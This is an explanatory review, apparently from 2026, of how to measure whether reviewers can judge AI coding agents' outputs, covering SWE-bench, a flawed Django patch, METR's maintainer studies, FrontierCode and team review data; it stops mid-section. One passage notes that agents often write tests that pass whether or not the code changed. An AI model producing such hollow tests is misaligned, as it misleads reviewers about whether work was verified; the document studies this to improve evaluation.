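# Measuring how reviewable AI agents' outputs are

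## What a reviewer has to decide, and what makes an output reviewable

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a programming task over many steps. It searches a project's files, edits them, runs programs and reads the results. The task often comes from an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request for a feature. When the agent stops, a reviewer has to accept or reject its output, usually a proposed code change with a description. Reviewers also have to accept or reject what other agents produce, such as proofs, data analyses and written reports.

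Most benchmarks for AI agents record task success, meaning whether the output does what the task required. Reviewability is how reliably and how quickly a given reviewer can tell from the output and its evidence whether to accept it. An agent's success rate can rise while its outputs become less reviewable, and a benchmark that records only success won't show the decline.

### What arrives for review

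Programmers share code changes as diffs. A diff lists the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. It marks each new line with a plus sign and each deleted line with a minus sign, and includes a few unchanged lines around them for context. A pull request is a request for a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, to merge a change. It contains the diff, a title and a description. Many projects run their automated tests on every pull request and show the results next to the diff. An agent's pull request may also contain new tests, a summary of the work and sometimes the trace, a full log of the agent's steps.

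The reviewer reads the description to learn what the change is for, checks the diff against that purpose, looks for cases the change misses, and judges whether the tests would expose a fault. The reviewer may then ask the author questions before approving the change, requesting another version, or rejecting it.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about this decision, with matched questions on changes by people and changes by AI. When the author was an AI, 55.2% said their own reasoning through critical cases was what most often convinced them that they had verified a change enough to approve it, compared with 28.5% when the author was a person. If time ran out while part of a change was still uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI's change and 19.4% a person's. These are self-reports, and reviewers may behave differently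 under deadline, but the answers suggest that reviewers of agent-written code spend much of their effort imagining inputs that the code might mishandle.

### How hidden tests produce a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses tests instead of a reviewer to judge a model's code. It contains 2,294 resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project merged and the tests that came with the fix. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a diff that a program can apply automatically.

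The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, neither of which the model can see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. The remaining tests pass both before and after a correct fix, and they check whether the patch broke existing behavior. The median task has 51 of these. A task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test in both sets passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

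Nothing else about the patch affects the score. The human reference fixes edit 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average, but an agent that resolved the same issue with 600 lines across a dozen files, and explained none of them, would earn the same point. This hardly mattered in 2023, because the best model in the original experiments resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). People will want to merge patches from an agent that succeeds four times in five, and a reviewer then has to find the ones that fail.

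### A guard that looks right

One failed patch for Django, a widely used Python web framework, shows how hard that can be. The patch comes from a set of agent traces that Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a study of AI reviewers.

Django programmers can find the database records in which a field is empty by writing the field's name followed by `__isnull` and setting it to `True`. Setting it to `False` finds the records in which the field has a value. Django also accepted non-boolean values, such as numbers and strings. In *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, a ticket in Django's public tracker, Ericson reported that these values worked in simple queries but failed silently in some queries that join several tables. Ericson asked for an error whenever the value is anything other than `True` or `False`.

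The agent added a check at the right place in the code, along with a test for the new behaviour. Reconstructed in outline, with an invented error message, the core of the diff looks like this:

```diff
 def as_sql(self, compiler, connection):
+    if self.rhs not in (True, False):
+        raise ValueError("isnull needs a boolean")
     sql, params = compiler.compile(self.lhs)
```

Here `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied. Read as English, the new condition matches the request exactly, which was to raise an error if the value is not `True` or `False`. Python evaluates it differently. According to Glenn's *Inaccuracy about "in" keyword for list and tuple*, a report on Python's bug tracker, an `in` expression is true if any element of the list is the same object as the value or is equal to it. *PEP 285* (van Rossum, 2002) made booleans a subtype of the integers, so `True == 1` and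 `False == 0`. The integer 1 therefore counts as being in the list, so the condition is false, no error follows, and the integer goes into the query as before.

A Django maintainer, Mariusz Felisiak, had sketched a different condition on the ticket, `not isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which tests the type of the value instead of comparing it with two constants. The two conditions agree on most inputs and part on a few:

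| Value supplied | Agent's condition | Maintainer's condition |
|---|---|---|
| `True` or `False` | no error | no error |
| `'false'` (a string) | error | error |
| `2` | error | error |
| `1` | no error | error |
| `0` | no error | error |

A regression test that supplied a string would pass under either condition. The uncaught inputs are also the likely ones in practice. Felisiak remarked on the ticket that many people probably write 1 and 0 instead of booleans.

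The official fail-to-pass test failed on the agent's patch, and Guo and colleagues labelled the patch a real omission. Debian's copy of Django's test file probably contains that test. It supplies the integer 1 in all four of its cases, so the agent's condition could not have passed. But the test also requires a deprecation warning with fixed wording, and the ticket's description doesn't mention such a warning. A patch with the maintainer's condition and a plain error would therefore have failed too. The rule about 1 and `True` shows that the agent got the condition wrong, but the test failure alone is only weak evidence of this.

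### A relation between output, evidence and reviewer

How reviewable that patch was depends on who reviewed it and what information they had. A programmer who remembers that Python's booleans are integers may see the fault in a few seconds, while someone who mostly writes Java may read the same line ten times and approve it. Showing the second reviewer the result of one query run with the value 1 largely removes the difference between them.

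It therefore makes sense to define reviewability for an output together with its accompanying evidence and a particular reviewer with a given amount of time. Guo and colleagues take nearly this position. They ask whether the evidence lets the reviewer make a reliable decision, and they evaluate the pairing of evidence and reviewer against the true status of the patch.

They also sort evidence by who vouches for it. Testimony is the agent's own text, such as a summary saying that non-boolean values now raise an error, or test results copied from the agent's log. Structured evidence is material the review system has selected and arranged but not checked, such as a table that matches each requirement to the lines meant to satisfy it. Grounded evidence is backed by a check that someone other than the agent ran. In the Django case, the query with the value 1 would be grounded evidence that contradicts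 the testimony.

Four neighbouring properties are easy to confuse with reviewability.

*Correctness* is a property of the output alone, so the Django patch would be wrong even if nobody reviewed it. A correct change can be hard to review if it arrives as one undivided block with no reasons given, while a failing check that shows where the defect is can make a wrong change easy to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) allows that even an unfinished change may be reviewable if it states its intent and open questions clearly enough for a reviewer to respond usefully.

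*Mergeability* is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change as it stands. That depends on matters outside the review, such as whether the project wants the feature, so a maintainer can quickly and fully understand a change and still decline it.

*Maintainability* is how easily people can change the code in later years. Three lines that hard-code one customer's tax rate are quick to check but a nuisance to maintain.

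*Insight into the model's internal reasoning* is knowledge of how the model arrived at the output. A reviewer can reject the Django condition without knowing why the model wrote it, just as a referee can find a gap in a proof without knowing how the prover found the proof. Even a complete view of the reasoning might not help, because the reasoning may contain the same mistake as the code. If the agent hands over its written reasoning, the reviewer can use it as the agent's own account of its work.

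### Where the term comes from

The first empirical definition of reviewability predates coding agents. In *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review*, Ram, Sawant and colleagues (2018) asked which features of a change make the reviewer's work easier, rather than which predict acceptance. Earlier research had focused on acceptance and delay, and found that both depend heavily on things an author can do little about, including who the author is.

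They worked in three stages. First they went through 22 academic papers and 21 blogs, white papers and contribution guidelines, and drew out ten themes:

- the description of the change
- its scope, meaning how many parts of the system it touches
- code churn, the number of lines and files changed
- code quality
- code style
- commit history, the sequence of smaller saved steps that make up the change
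- whether the change mixes several unrelated purposes
- the nature of the change, such as a bug fix or a new feature
- how actively developers are working on that part of the system
- whether tests come with it

Next they interviewed ten professional developers, from companies including Microsoft and Google and from one open-source project. Each first reviewed three real pull requests, which kept the discussion concrete. Nine of the ten stressed that a description must explain why the change exists as well as what it does. The tenth trusted only the code, saying "the code cannot lie and users do lie." Nearly all preferred small changes, with a rule-of-thumb limit of about 250 lines. The developer who trusted only the code objected that some problems need more code, and preferred to measure a change by how much functionality it adds.

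In the last stage, the researchers built a tool that prompted reviewers to rate, from one to five stars, a change they had just reviewed. It collected ratings of 98 changes from 35 reviewers on nine projects. Small changes and changes with good descriptions mostly got four or five stars, but one reviewer praised a change for being small and still gave it one star because it had no description.

Ram and colleagues concluded that a change is more reviewable when its author explains it well, keeps it to a proper size and a single purpose, and follows the project's style. Description, commit history and size mattered most. Tests mattered surprisingly little: nine of the ten interviewees only glanced to see whether there were any, and most of the rated changes without tests still scored four or five stars.

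They also found only a weak link with acceptance. One pull request to Mockito, a testing library, addressed three separate problems in a disorganized series of temporary commits. The reviewers asked for several rounds of rework and then merged it. This took up their time but didn't change the outcome, so it wouldn't show up in a record of merged and rejected changes. Developers in companies described the same pattern of sending a hard-to-read change back for tidying and accepting it later. The open-source maintainers were more willing to reject one outright.

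The stars measured how easy the review felt. Nobody checked whether reviewers of five-star changes caught more of the defects in them, and a short, well-explained, neatly formatted change can still be wrong. The Django patch is probably an example. Size, description and commit history are therefore only possible causes of reviewability, and their effect on reviewers' decisions remains to be shown. The 2018 results may also not carry over to agents, because a person who writes a clear account of a change has usually understood it, whereas a language model can write a fluent account of a change that does not work.

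### From catch rate to defects in accepted work

Decisions can be measured directly if someone knows which outputs are defective. Suppose an agent produces a stream of outputs and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. Four quantities describe what happens:

- **Success rate, s**: the share of outputs that are acceptable.
- **Catch rate, c**: the share of defective outputs that the reviewer rejects.
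- **Over-rejection rate, o**: the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer rejects.
- **Review time, t**: the average time the reviewer spends on one output, whatever the verdict.

The catch rate means little without the over-rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on both.

For a team that depends on the software, the pressing question is how much of what it has accepted is defective. An output is defective with probability 1 − s, and a defective output gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − c. Multiplying the two gives the share of all outputs that are both defective and accepted, (1 − s)(1 − c). By the same reasoning the share that are both acceptable and accepted is s(1 − o). Dividing the first by the sum of both gives the share of accepted outputs that are defective:

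(1 − s)(1 − c) / [(1 − s)(1 − c) + s(1 − o)]

Take two agents, with invented numbers. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time, and reviewers catch 60% of its defective outputs. Agent B succeeds 85% of the time, but its defects are harder to see and reviewers catch only 30%. In both cases reviewers wrongly turn down 10% of the good work. Out of 1,000 outputs from each:

| | Agent A (s = 0.80, c = 0.60, o = 0.10) | Agent B (s = 0.85, c = 0.30, o = 0.10) |
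|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 200 | 150 |
| Defective and accepted | 80 | 105 |
| Acceptable and accepted | 720 | 765 |
| All accepted | 800 | 870 |
| Defective share of accepted work | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Agent B would rank higher than agent A on any leaderboard of task success, but it leaves more defects in the codebase, both in number and as a share of accepted work. Reviewers would have to catch about 43% of agent B's defects, instead of 30%, for its accepted work to be as clean as agent A's.

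The result is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted output is defective equal (1 − s)/s multiplied by (1 − c)/(1 − o). The first factor depends only on the agent's success rate, and the second is the effect of review. If c equals o, the reviewer rejects good and bad work at the same rate, so the second factor is 1 and review takes time without lowering the defective share. For agent A the second factor is 0.44, and review cuts the defective share from 20% to 10%. For agent B it is 0.78, and the share falls only from 15% to 12%.

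Review time is a separate factor. Because the reviewer also spends time on outputs that are rejected, each acceptable output that gets through takes t / [s(1 − o)] of reviewing time. If agent A's outputs took 20 minutes each to review and agent B's took 30 (again, invented figures), each acceptable output that got through would take about 28 minutes for A and 39 for B.

The formula assumes that every review ends in a yes or a no. Guo and colleagues also allow the answer "uncertain" and count those cases in the denominators. The share of defects accepted is then smaller than 1 − c, so one has to measure it directly, along with the share of good work accepted.

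The catch rate c can mislead as a measure of an agent's reviewability because it also depends on which defects the agent produces. Suppose agent B is agent A with its obvious blunders removed. B's remaining defects are the ones reviewers always found hard to catch, so the catch rate drops even though no single output has become harder to review. To separate this effect from a real loss of reviewability, an experimenter has to hold the defects constant, for instance by planting the same known errors in both agents' work.

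### The case for measuring it

The argument for measuring reviewability has three premises: tests are incomplete, someone must decide whether to accept the output, and reviewers' time is scarce. If all three hold, a team cannot tell from the success rate alone what it will end up merging or how much time the checking will take.

There is strong evidence that tests are often incomplete, even in benchmarks that experts have checked carefully. Three engineers had independently screened every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, or roughly 16% of the benchmark, and the higher figure does not apply to the tasks that weren't audited. Most of these flaws caused tests to fail correct solutions, but tests can also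 pass incorrect ones. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the newer SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that roughly 30% of tasks were broken, including some whose tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to human auditors, and in 4.1% according to an automated pipeline. Tests in ordinary projects have usually been checked less carefully than the tests in these benchmarks.

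Better tests would help, and where a formal check covers everything that matters, little is left to review. But someone must still confirm that the check matches what people wanted. In the Django case, that means noticing that 1 is a value worth testing.

The second premise is hard to avoid. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. A team that stopped human inspection would still merge some outputs and discard others. Whatever made that choice would have its own catch rate and over-rejection rate, so the same formula would apply.

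The effort a review takes matters because reviewers have limited time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues describe reviewer attention as a limited project resource. Agents make code easier to produce without making it correspondingly easier to check, and the number of changes waiting for review has grown. They use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that passes to the reviewer when a change arrives without reasons, validation or an owner who will answer for it later. A reviewer with unlimited time could fill almost any of these gaps by rerunning the code, rewriting it and asking questions, but one with twenty minutes depends on what the agent handed over. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues therefore propose that evaluations of coding agents should count the verification burden the agents impose on reviewers.

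## What existing benchmarks measure beyond passing tests

Several evaluations of coding agents now measure more than whether patches pass hidden tests. Most try to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch, either by showing it to them or by building their standards into an automatic grader. In these evaluations, many patches pass the tests but fall short of what maintainers would accept. The results are much less informative about whether a reviewer would notice a bad patch.

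### Maintainers review patches that passed

The most direct evidence comes from people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of existing attempts at the benchmark by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

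The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. METR did not reveal whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though a maintainer could sometimes have recognized an old patch or guessed from the style. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and rated the patch's progress toward being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

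METR asked maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. First, they had no test results or style checks, because continuous integration, the automatic checks that a project runs on every pull request, does not work on a project's old state. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. Second, because nobody had instructed the agents to write proper tests, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favors the agents.

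Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests, and the main result is based on these. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. It checked this assumption with the other 31 pull requests, which had failed the tests. These covered 27 issues, and the maintainers approved a failing patch for only one of them.

On average, maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' work was 24.2 percentage points below its test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR summarizes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

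### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The 24.2-point figure is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. They accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), even though their own projects had merged all of them. Reviewers that strict would also reject some good AI patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

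Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps together are enough to recover the averages behind them. Let p be the share of attempts that pass the tests and m the share that maintainers accept:

p − m = 34.9

p − m/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so m is about 22.7% and p about 57.6%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 33.4%. So maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

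The correction is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in it. A standard 95% interval for 32 out of 47 is about 55% to 81%. The gap would shrink to about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and grow to about 30 with a baseline of 81%. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the published standard error suggests, but there is a gap at both ends of the interval.

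Maintainers rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of their rejections were probably over finishing touches. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch passed if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers sorted their reasons for rejecting patches into three main kinds. Some patches failed to resolve the issue or contained bugs, which METR calls a core functionality failure. Others fixed the issue but broke other code. The rest had poor code quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

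The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. Acceptance hardly rose with Claude Opus 4. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

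A quality complaint concerns code that may still work, and the reviewer can usually see the problem by reading the diff. A core functionality failure is a fault that the tests missed and a person found, which is what review is supposed to achieve. METR reports no separate check that these faults were real, such as a new test that fails on the patch. It also does not know how many similar faults the maintainers overlooked.

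### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainer acceptance over the period. If that continued, benchmark scores would become steadily more misleading as a guide to maintainer acceptance. METR considers the evidence weak, for reasons visible in its own breakdowns.

| Sample | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) | Standard error of the growth |
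|---|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row. Its estimated growth depends on which models and projects are included, and is negative for scikit-learn. Five models are too few to establish whether the gap grows.

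METR also expressed the difference as task length, estimating how long a person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each had a single attempt, while a human contributor normally revises after getting comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The study used one agent setup and old issues, and its newest model dates from late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 24-point figure may not hold for current agents.

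### An earlier study with a harsher result

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then examined one attempt per task, 15 in all after exclusions, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

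They looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from core functionality, the failures were about as common in attempts that passed as in attempts that did not, though four passing attempts are weak evidence for this. The researchers compared the agent's work with the human version and estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing attempt mergeable, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15 attempts. They described these estimates as very rough.

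The two studies found acceptance rates of zero in 2025 and about half in 2026, but these rates can't be compared directly because the studies measured different things. In the 2025 study, METR's own staff reviewed the code and knew that an AI had written it. They counted missing tests against the agent, whereas maintainers in the later study were told to overlook them, and they had no human patches as a baseline. The tasks were also far larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, against about 17 in the later sample.

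Even without those differences, zero out of four is weak evidence. If reviewers accepted 39% of passing patches, as the maintainers did in the later study, they would reject all four about one time in seven.

The estimate of repair time is the part of this study closest to reviewability, because it expresses the burden on the recipient in minutes. But it covers only the work of fixing a patch after someone has found what is wrong with it. METR did not estimate the time needed to find the problems.

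### Maintainers' standards as an automatic grader

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model, so FrontierCode collects their judgment once and reuses it. Lu, Pan and colleagues presented the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) on behalf of Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they help maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, and the agent has to work out unstated expectations from the code and the project's guidelines.

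For every task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a mergeable solution should meet. Different kinds of criteria call for different checks:

| What the criterion covers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| The change does its job | Runs hidden tests, which an AI model may first adapt to the names and wording the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code passes build and style checks | Runs the project's own commands |
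| The agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| The change stays within scope | Checks which files changed, how many lines, and sometimes whether the edits stay inside a given function |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | Has an AI model grade the diff against written instructions |

Some criteria are blockers, which the maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, so a patch that earns eight of ten possible points scores 80%. Lu and colleagues run each model five times and average the results.

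Agents often write tests that would pass whether or not the code had changed. The check on the agent's tests exposes these by running them on the original code, but it can't show whether the tests are thorough. With the Django patch described earlier, a test that supplied a string would fail on the old code, as the criterion requires, and pass on the agent's patch, even though the patch would still let the number 1 through.

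One of the published tasks shows how a working change can fail. The agent has to create a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. With placeholder messages, the difference looks like this:

```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
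LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, the second version would send only half the warning there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

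### Current scores and who reports them

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a neighboring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

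| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The share of solutions that pass every blocker is at least as high as the 45.5% score, and probably higher, because a solution that passes them all can still lose points on the other criteria. The score is therefore not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

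Cognition has a commercial interest in these numbers because it also develops coding models, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with that model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. In the newer version, SWE-2 drops from third to sixth among the eight models listed, which suggests that Cognition did not tune the benchmark to favor its own model. However, outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that they don't leak into training data. The scores also depend partly on the software that runs each model. That software varies between models and includes Devin, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

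Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, provides some outside checking of FrontierCode 2.0, which has a weight of 15% in its main index. For its separate ranking of coding agents, *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the firm runs 132 FrontierCode tasks itself, three times each, and gives zero to attempts that looked up the solution. Its own runs guard against errors in running the benchmark, but any mistakes in Cognition's tasks and rubrics would carry over.

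FrontierCode grades two of the features that Ram and colleagues linked to easier review, limited scope and consistent style. None of its grading categories covers the description of the change, which was among the features that mattered most. Nobody reviews the individual patches, so the benchmark can't produce a catch rate or a review time.

### Code that someone has to extend

Another group of evaluations measures what happens after code is accepted. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to keep extending its own earlier code as the requirements change. The benchmark tracks how much of the code is redundant or duplicated, and how much of its complexity is concentrated in a few large functions. Both plausibly make a program harder to read, and a computer can easily measure them at every step. But the benchmark does not test whether people overlook more faults in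 code that scores badly.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) tested how easily developers could extend code that others had written with an AI assistant. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, different developers extended the resulting code without AI help. Those who worked on the AI-assisted code were slightly faster and produced code of slightly higher measured quality, but neither difference was statistically significant overall.

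This is reassuring about maintainability, and it bears on reviewability to the extent that people must understand code to extend it. But the newcomers did not have to decide whether the feature they inherited was correct, and a person can build on a faulty function without noticing the fault. The first-phase developers also worked alongside their assistants and could discard bad suggestions, whereas an agent working alone hands over code that nobody has filtered this way.

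### Why a maintainer's verdict does not measure reviewability

The patches in these studies show that a patch's mergeability doesn't determine how reviewable it is. Claude Opus 4.8's logging patch was not mergeable, but a reviewer who knew the rule it broke could see the violation in two adjacent lines. The Django patch was also wrong, but its condition read like a direct translation of the request. A mergeability benchmark with a good enough grader would give both patches zero, even though a reviewer would be far more likely to approve the Django patch.

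METR's baseline adjustment has the same blind spot. Refusing a good human patch is over-rejection, so if all 47 human patches were acceptable, the over-rejection rate o was 32%. Dividing by 0.68 corrects for that. It makes no correction for the opposite mistake, accepting a patch that should have failed. In the notation introduced earlier, with s now standing for the share of test-passing AI patches that are truly acceptable and c for the catch rate, the share that maintainers accept is

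s(1 − o) + (1 − s)(1 − c)

The maintainers accepted 39.4% of these patches. That one number fits very different situations, depending on how many bad patches they caught:

| Assumed catch rate | Truly acceptable share of test-passing patches | Defective share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 90% | 51% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 30% |

METR's adjusted figure corresponds to the first row, in which maintainers never accept a bad patch. The study's data would look the same if maintainers accepted one in five bad patches, but nearly a third of the patches they accepted would then be defective.

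The 31 patches that had failed the tests come closest to filling this gap. Maintainers approved a failing patch on only one of 27 issues, which might suggest a catch rate of about 96%. They rejected only about 61% of the AI patches that passed, so they were probably reacting to real faults in the failing ones. But METR did not choose the failing patches at random, and some may have been easy to reject for their style alone. METR also attributed the one approval to an error in the tests, but the maintainer could equally have missed a fault, and the verdict alone is not enough to tell which happened.

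Maintainers do miss faults. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition audited the solutions that the projects had adopted. In one, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition confirmed by human review and reported to the project. The benchmark's reference solution now differs from the original pull request in 80% of the tasks, partly because the audits repeatedly found overlooked edge cases.

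Both projects also gathered material that could have been used to measure reviewability directly. METR's maintainers recorded how long each review took and how confident they were, but its published results concern the verdicts, reasons and progress ratings. FrontierCode's task authors write deliberately wrong solutions, try to get them past the rubric, and tighten the criteria whenever one succeeds. Because the faults in these solutions are known, they could also test whether human reviewers catch them, but so far Cognition has used them only to test the grader.

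## What the records of working software teams show

Sites that host code, such as GitHub, keep a timestamped log of each pull request. Researchers have used these logs to estimate how much effort reviewers spend on agents' changes in ordinary work. At firms that adopted coding agents, review has become slower and involves more discussion. It is much less clear whether agents' changes are harder to judge, because the delays and comments can have several other causes.

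### How to read effort from a log

Suppose a developer opens a pull request at 9:00 on Monday. A reviewer requests a change at 15:00, the developer uploads a revision at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the reviewer approves and merges it at 11:00. The log gives a time to first review of 6 hours, a time to merge of 26 hours, two review rounds and one change request. The log doesn't record how long the reviewer spent reading, which could have been ten minutes or two hours.

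| Measure | What it counts | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first review | Hours from opening to the first review | Reviewers' workload, time zones, priorities |
| Time to merge | Hours from opening to merging | Slow authors, slow tests, release dates |
| Review rounds | Exchanges between reviewer and author | An author who misreads the comments |
| Change requests | Formal demands for a new version | Stricter rules or stricter reviewers |
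| Comments per pull request | Remarks on the change | Its size, and the habits of the team |
| Merged with no human review | Merged changes with no review by a person | Reviews that happen outside the site |

All six measure the review time t indirectly. None gives the catch rate, because the log does not record which changes were defective.

### Slower review at firms that adopt agents

The largest study of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data combine activity on GitHub with calendars, records of AI use and tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026.

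Firms that adopt agents may differ from those that don't, so Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at a firm that has just adopted agents with the change over the same months at firms that have not. In an invented example, if approval time rises from 20 to 32 hours at the adopters and from 20 to 22 hours at the others, the estimated effect is 12 − 2 = 10 hours. The method assumes that without adoption both groups would have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons plausibly unrelated to how fast the firm is growing.

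Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the November estimates for coding agents:

| Outcome | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
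| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The August version of the paper also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about that version, reports that change requests per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The paper's estimates are consistent with the claim about size, since lines of code rose 30% and pull requests 23%, or about 6% more lines per pull request. Larger pull requests are therefore unlikely to explain most of the extra change requests.

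The exact figures are not fully settled. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but the November estimate is above that limit. A separate study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), supports the general pattern. It also found that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain from AI coding tools before software is released.

### Waiting time and reading time

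Longer approval times do not show that agents' changes are harder to review. Chen and Stratton recorded adoption for each firm, so their estimates average over both agent-written and human-written changes, which wait in the same queue.

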